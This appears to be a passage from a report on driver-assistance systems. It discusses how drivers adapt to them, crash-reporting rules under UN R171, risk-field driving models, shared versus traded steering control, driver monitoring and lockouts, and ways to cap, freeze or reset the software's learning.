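Monitoring works only if it covers the behaviour in question. Under Regulation 171, manufacturers must report serious collisions that they learn of if the system was on at the time or in the five seconds before. A collision is serious if someone was injured and needed medical help, or if it set off airbags or similar protection. At least once a year, they must also report the distance driven, how often the system switched itself off, and how often the car had to stop because the driver did not respond to warnings.

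That last figure could improve as supervision gets worse. Drivers who learn to answer a reminder just before it escalates will trigger fewer emergency stops, much as lockouts became rarer in Mueller's study. The regulation also requires data on the share of distance driven with the speed set above the limit, which could reveal one well-known adaptation, but not on ordinary reminders or the time drivers spend looking away. The required data are all fleet totals, so they would not show how individual drivers change.

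An amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025) helps approval authorities exchange incident reports through a common database. A further proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would add safety management duties while cars are in use, and the working party sent it for a vote in November 2026. ETSC still objects that the EU has no central agency to investigate these crashes, whereas manufacturers in the United States must report them to NHTSA. Monitoring also depends on the manufacturer staying in business, and in May 2026 Germany asked what would happen to these duties if a manufacturer closed (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

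Staged release limits how many people are exposed to a system while evidence is still being collected. Mercedes-Benz, which in November 2026 received Germany's first approval for assisted driving from start to destination, plans to offer it to early users in Stuttgart and Munich before a wider launch in the first half of 2027. An early stage can reveal a habit only if it lasts long enough for the habit to form. The early users also have to resemble later ones, and it is doubtful that the first FSD Beta users did. The EU has not yet decided whether to approve Tesla's current supervised system and has postponed the meeting to 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

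## Designs that prevent or limit unwanted adaptation

Engineers cannot predict every habit drivers will form, but they can design cars that make harmful habits less likely or less damaging. Melman and colleagues propose a three-part approach called "symbiotic driving". Engineers should build knowledge of how people drive into the car's algorithm, so that driver and car disagree less often. They should predict how drivers will change once the car assists them. They should also design the controls so that drivers can feel and correct the disagreements that remain.

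### Putting human driving into the algorithm

David Abbink, who helped propose the approach, described a typical disagreement in an interview with TU Delft, his university. A television presenter was driving him along a narrow back road in a car with driver support when another car came towards them. The presenter moved right to make room and crossed the white line. The car beeped and turned the steering wheel back to the left just as the other car was passing, then braked hard enough to throw a cameraman forward. The presenter had driven sensibly, but the software treated crossing the line as an error. Drivers who experience this may stop using the system.

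Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, try to capture what drivers find acceptable. Their model uses a *driver's risk field*, which represents where the driver believes the car could be in the next few seconds. The field is strongest just ahead of the car and fades with distance. It is wider than the car, because people perceive and steer imprecisely. Every point in the scene also has a cost, which is 0 in the driver's own lane, 500 beyond the edge of the road and 2,500 where there is another car. The model multiplies the two and adds up the results:

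perceived risk = sum over all points of (field strength × cost)

Along the path that the car would follow if the driver held the wheel still, the field strength is:

field strength = 0.0064 × (distance ahead − 3.5 × speed)²

Distance is in metres and speed in metres per second. The field extends as far as the car travels in 3.5 seconds. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the field strength 20 metres ahead is 1.4. At twice the speed it is 16, so a parked car there adds about 11 times as much to the perceived risk. The field also widens as the driver turns the wheel, which makes sharp bends feel riskier than gentle ones.

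A controller then tries to reach a desired speed while keeping the perceived risk below a threshold. If the car is below its desired speed, the controller works as follows:

1. If the risk is below the threshold, the car follows the direction of the road and speeds up.
2. If the risk is above the threshold, the controller looks for a steering angle that would bring it back below. If there is one, the car turns just far enough and continues to speed up.
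3. If steering is not enough, the car takes the least risky angle and slows down.

The controller accepts any lane position where the risk is low enough. Ordinary lane-keeping support that aims for the centre of the lane would push against a driver who is content to drive slightly to one side.

Kolekar and colleagues set the model's parameters from the driving of one 25-year-old man in a simulator. They compared its behaviour with published studies of seven situations, including bends, narrow lanes, parked cars and overtaking. The model mostly changed speed and position in the same direction as real drivers, but the comparison did not test whether the changes were the right size. The model also has clear gaps. After overtaking, it does not fully return to its own lane, because it does not account for the risk of oncoming traffic still out of view. At a junction, it would speed up because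 there is more open road.

A car that drives like this should provoke fewer corrections, but it could still gradually replace its driver, because the risk field does not distinguish the driver's steering from the software's. Human-like driving may even encourage drivers to rely on the car too much. Kolekar and colleagues cite research suggesting that people trust technology more when its abilities seem human.

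### Predicting how drivers will respond

The same model might predict adaptation. Kolekar and colleagues expect haptic guidance to make drivers less uncertain about where the car will go, which would narrow the field and let them drive faster before reaching their threshold. Researchers have observed speeding with such guidance, but Kolekar and colleagues have not yet used the model to calculate how much faster drivers would go. Speed may also be the hardest part to predict. *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields* (2022) fitted a related model to simulator data and predicted drivers' paths reasonably well, but predicted their acceleration and braking less accurately.

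Engineers who expect drivers to speed up can make the support fade above a chosen speed, as in the haptic guidance experiment. De Winter, who argues against Abbink in their published debate, prefers intelligent speed adaptation, which limits engine power so that the car cannot exceed a safe or legal speed. The limiter is more certain to work, but it takes a choice away from the driver. Fading support keeps that choice but withdraws help from drivers who are going fast and may need it most. Neither design prevents drivers from using the spare effort to look at a phone. Drivers might also get used to driving fast without support, which a 13-minute test could not show.

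### Evidence for symbiotic driving

The remaining part of the approach is haptic shared control. With it, the presenter on the back road would have felt the steering wheel resist gently as she moved over, and could have overridden it without switching the support off. The car could also have learned from her correction.

Melman and colleagues state that symbiotic driving outperformed simpler designs on a test track and avoided undesirable emergent behaviour in simulators, but they cite no study for either claim. Abbink told TU Delft that his team had built the design into Nissan test vehicles in autumn 2019 and compared it with standard shared and traded control. He said it did best in every test, but gave no figures.

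De Winter and colleagues describe a test-track study, then unpublished, that probably belongs to the same project. The car's path passed uncomfortably close to a parked car. Under traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. Under shared control, they could correct the path with the automation still on, but felt it pushing back. The drivers preferred shared control.

These tests suggest that the design reduces conflict and that drivers like it, but they do not show how drivers behave once they are used to it. Once the car has learned from corrections and needs few more, its driver might have less reason to pay attention, so the claim about emergent behaviour needs a test lasting months.

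### The debate over shared and traded control

De Winter and colleagues list six pitfalls of automation. The table shows how Abbink thinks haptic shared control helps with each, and how de Winter replies.

| Pitfall | Abbink, for shared control | De Winter, for traded control |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the traffic or of what the automation is doing | Drivers continuously feel what the automation intends | The forces can be too weak to feel, so drivers may not know whether it is on |
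| Loss of skill | Drivers keep steering | Physical guidance can hamper learning, and nobody knows the long-term effects |
| Too little work, then suddenly too much | Drivers have a steady amount to do | Warnings to hold the wheel add work |
| Behavioural adaptation | It still happens, but designers can plan for it | Drivers sped up with shared control, and a speed limiter would prevent this |
| Misuse | Drivers feel the system's limits and trust it less blindly | Serious crashes are rare, and engineers learn from them |
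| Disuse | Drivers can correct the system without switching it off | Conflicting forces annoy drivers, who may then switch it off |

Abbink's best evidence concerns silent failures. In a simulator study by Flemisch and others, the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers using haptic shared control stayed on, but all those who had been supervising the automation ran off the road. George and colleagues' motorcyclist experiment also found faster reactions under shared control. *SAE Level-3 Automation* (2021), another simulator comparison, reports that haptic shared control improved safety when drivers took over from a system that had been doing all the driving.

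De Winter replies that such failures are rare and that shared control adds little the rest of the time. On a narrow simulated road, it reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of the lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. Shared control also leaves room for human error. De Winter uses a simulator experiment on emergency steering by Bhardwaj and others to estimate the number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99 per cent of them and into danger in the rest. There would be 10 collisions if the automation steered alone, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

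This is a good argument for automatic emergency steering, but a weaker one for letting a Level 2 system steer continuously on its own, because the calculation starts after an emergency has arisen. A system that steers continuously can also cause emergencies, for example by steering towards a motorcyclist it has not detected, and the calculation should include these.

The two sides differ mainly in how capable they expect automation to be. Abbink accepts that traded control is better once manufacturers can take responsibility for what the car does. Petermeijer, the third author, proposes basing the choice on how complex the surroundings are, because this determines how much warning a driver gets. On a simple motorway, the car can request a takeover well in advance, and drivers with plenty of time seldom make mistakes. In moderately complex traffic, there may be no time for a request, so the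 driver's hands should already be on the wheel. In the busiest city streets, even shared control may have to be switched off.

Adaptation complicates this compromise, because drivers use systems on roads they were not designed for. Designers who choose traded control for motorways should expect some owners to use it in towns. Petermeijer also points out that there is little evidence that physical involvement keeps drivers mentally involved, which is the main promise of shared control. After long use, a driver might keep her hands on the wheel without paying attention.

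### Monitoring and lockouts

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes measures attention more directly than a sensor that detects torque on the steering wheel. The American Automobile Association compared the two in *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022). According to Autoblog (2022), it tested a Cadillac and a Subaru with cameras, and a Tesla and a Hyundai with steering-wheel sensors. When drivers were not trying to deceive the systems, the cameras detected inattention far sooner than the wheel sensors did. But drivers who did try could fool all four systems for dangerously long periods.

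Drivers can adapt to a camera by learning how briefly they can glance at the road and still pass its check. IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* therefore recommends monitoring attention in several ways at once. A driver who has learned to nudge the wheel would then also have to look ahead, although she could still be daydreaming. Drivers seem willing to accept such monitoring. In a survey in IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation*, most said they would be comfortable with wheel sensors and with cameras that watch their hands or face.

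IIHS also rates these monitors. According to Kelley Blue Book, IIHS testers block the camera, hide the driver's face, look down and take their hands off the wheel. This encourages manufacturers to defend against known tricks, so the tests will need to change as drivers find new ones.

Lockouts give drivers a reason to respond to warnings, but drivers in the month-long Tesla study learned to respond just before the warnings escalated. A manufacturer could instead count every first reminder towards a lockout. This would be unfair with a torque sensor, because many reminders appear while the driver is already holding the wheel, so a stricter lockout needs a more accurate monitor first. A stricter lockout also reduces safety if locked-out drivers remain distracted and no longer have the car's support.

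None of these studies followed the same drivers for months with cameras and with wheel sensors, so it is unknown whether the camera's advantage lasts once drivers have learned how it works.

### Cooperative steering

Some cars keep lane centring on while the driver steers within the lane, which engineers call cooperative steering. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 American owners in *Design intent gets lost in translation*. At the time, the Ford and Nissan systems were cooperative, while the Tesla and General Motors systems switched off lane centring whenever the driver steered.

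The owners watched videos filmed from a car like their own with the automation on. In one, the road was clear. In another, the car overtook a pickup truck whose trailer was close to the lane line. In a third, the truck swerved in and out of its lane before the car overtook it. The table shows how much more or less likely owners of cooperative systems were than other owners to give each answer.

| Answer | Clear road | Truck close to the line | Swerving truck |
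|---|---|---|---|
| Would steer to one side of the lane | 36% more likely | 26% more likely | 29% more likely |
| Would have no hands on the wheel | No significant difference | 40% less likely | 48% less likely |

The owners had owned their cars for an average of 13 to 21 months, depending on the brand, so they had much longer experience with the automation than participants in most studies. But each person answered only once and said what they would do, which may differ from what they do on the road. The brands also attract different buyers and differ in other ways, so the steering design may not fully explain the difference in answers.

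If the design has an effect, most drivers are unaware of it. A majority of every group, including Tesla and General Motors owners, believed that their system stayed on while they steered. Cooperative steering also did not stop people from driving hands-free. Eighteen per cent of Ford owners said they always drove hands-free, compared with 8 per cent of General Motors owners, although both companies' systems allow it on certain roads.

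The main drawback of a design that requires continuous steering is that many drivers would rather avoid the effort. Only 13 to 18 per cent of each group preferred to be involved in the steering, and about two thirds or more preferred to let the system handle things. Such a design might therefore lead some owners to switch the system off.

### Showing drivers what the car has detected

A display can help drivers notice that the car has missed something. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people in a driving simulator. One group had no extra display. Another saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a third saw the car's planned path, and a fourth saw both. Each person experienced six silent failures, in which the car gave no warning of a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The pedestrian might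 have no box, or the planned path might run straight through the hazard.

People who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation about 0.6 points higher than people who saw no display. The average rating was 5.2. They also rated it higher than people who saw both displays, perhaps because the two together were too cluttered. The planned path mainly increased trust. It raised trust ratings by about 16 points on its own and 21 points with the boxes. The average trust rating across all participants was 46.

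Drivers took over in 85.5 per cent of the events, and no display had a significant direct effect on whether they did so. Wang and colleagues instead report an indirect effect, in which each display increased awareness and drivers with more awareness were more likely to take over. In their statistical model, the overall effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects:

boxes: 0.01 + 0.43 = 0.44

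planned path: −0.34 + 0.33 = −0.01

The direct effects are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the best estimate is that the boxes helped somewhat and that the planned path raised trust without improving takeovers. Showing the planned path could therefore make misuse more likely. The evidence for the indirect effect is also limited, because participants rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew the outcome.

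Drivers may also adapt to the boxes. If the boxes were correct for months, a driver might start to check the display instead of the road, but a missing box is useful only to someone who is also looking at the pedestrian. A single session cannot show whether this happens, especially one in which the system failed every few minutes, after a practice failure had shown people what to expect.

### Capping the machine's support

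Designers can also limit how far the automation changes. In the drift model, the driver's share of the work can fall to zero. Capping the automation's share kept the driver involved but lowered the combined performance of the driver and the automation.

A cap on the controller's authority matters most in a design that gives weaker drivers more help. *Personalized Shared Control for Automated Vehicles Considering Driving Capability and Styles* describes such a controller, tested with 18 drivers. The extra help makes sense if a driver is tired. But if she is out of practice, it gives her even less practice, and the controller may respond by taking still more authority, a loop that a cap would stop.

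*Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering* found in a simulator experiment that drivers' acceptance increased with the level of haptic support, up to a value of 1 on the researchers' scale. Capping support below that level might lead some drivers to choose another system. It would also withhold help from people who need it for reasons other than lack of practice.

Designers could limit the loss of safety by capping only everyday support and leaving emergency braking at full strength. Abbink argues that because emergency braking acts only at the last moment, drivers do not come to rely on it. This is probably true of most drivers, but one Australian sped because he expected his car to brake for him.

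### Slowing or freezing the machine's learning

In the drift model, slower learning delays the outcome but does not prevent it. It may also make the change harder to notice, since people in the laboratory games accounted better for a machine that responded quickly.

Freezing the learning after a set period has a more lasting effect. Suppose the driver and the automation start with shares of 0.60 and 0.35, as before, and engineers freeze the automation after 20 trips, when its share has reached 0.45. The driver continues to ease off until their combined performance is the 0.90 she considers good enough, so she settles at 0.45. If the engineers wait for 60 trips, the automation's share is 0.65 and she settles at 0.25, so the freeze has to come early.

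An early freeze is practical only if the software can learn enough in a short time. The risk-field model is promising because it needs only a handful of parameters for each driver, and Kolekar and colleagues estimated them from 20 simulated drives. However, frozen software cannot adapt to legitimate changes, such as a new owner or a driver's worsening eyesight. The car could let drivers restart the learning, but some would do so whenever they wanted more help. No study described here has compared frozen and continuously learning software in cars over several months.

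### Notice and retraining after updates

A manufacturer can tell drivers what an update changed and what they should do differently. Such notices take little effort to provide, but drivers can easily ignore them. In the survey on cooperative steering, 59 per cent of General Motors owners and 46 per cent of Ford owners believed their systems were not designed for extended hands-free driving, although they were. Meanwhile, 45 per cent of Tesla owners thought their system let them drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer, although it required hands on the wheel. If owners misunderstand such a basic and heavily advertised feature after more than a year, an on-screen message will probably not teach them about a subtle change in steering.

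Practice should work better. In a 1958 experiment that de Winter and colleagues describe, people learned to keep a model aircraft level and returned one or two years later. They performed worse at first but recovered within about 15 minutes. A car could prompt its owner to drive manually for a short stretch every week, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration asks airlines to encourage manual flying.

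Practising manual driving regularly would take time and reduce comfort, and drivers could adapt by doing all their practice on an easy, empty road. Regular manual driving would also maintain only their steering skill. To learn to notice when the automation has made a mistake, they would need to practise with simulated failures.

### Making changes easy to reverse

Drivers need to be able to overrule the car at any moment, and the force this takes affects whether they accept the system. Deylen's *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems* associates a poor experience with systems that require more force to override. But a system can also be too easy to override, as Tesla drivers found when they cancelled Autopilot's steering by accident. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues describe some manufacturers' compromise, a wheel that resists firmly at first and then gives way quickly if the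 driver keeps turning it.

A driver might also want to undo what the software has learned over months. This is risky because the driver has adapted too, and a reset does not immediately change her habits. In the drift model, the driver's share after 100 trips is 0.10 and the automation's is 0.85. Restoring the automation's original setting of 0.35 cuts their combined performance at once from 0.95 to 0.45. Even if the software then stays fixed and the driver closes a tenth of the gap after each trip, performance is only about 0.74 after ten trips.

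A gradual reset avoids most of this drop. If the software reduced its share by 0.005 per trip, returning to the original setting would take 100 trips, but performance would never fall below 0.85. But a driver who resets the software because it has learned something dangerous needs the change immediately. In that case, the car could switch the learned function off completely and tell her it is off, so that she does not expect its help.
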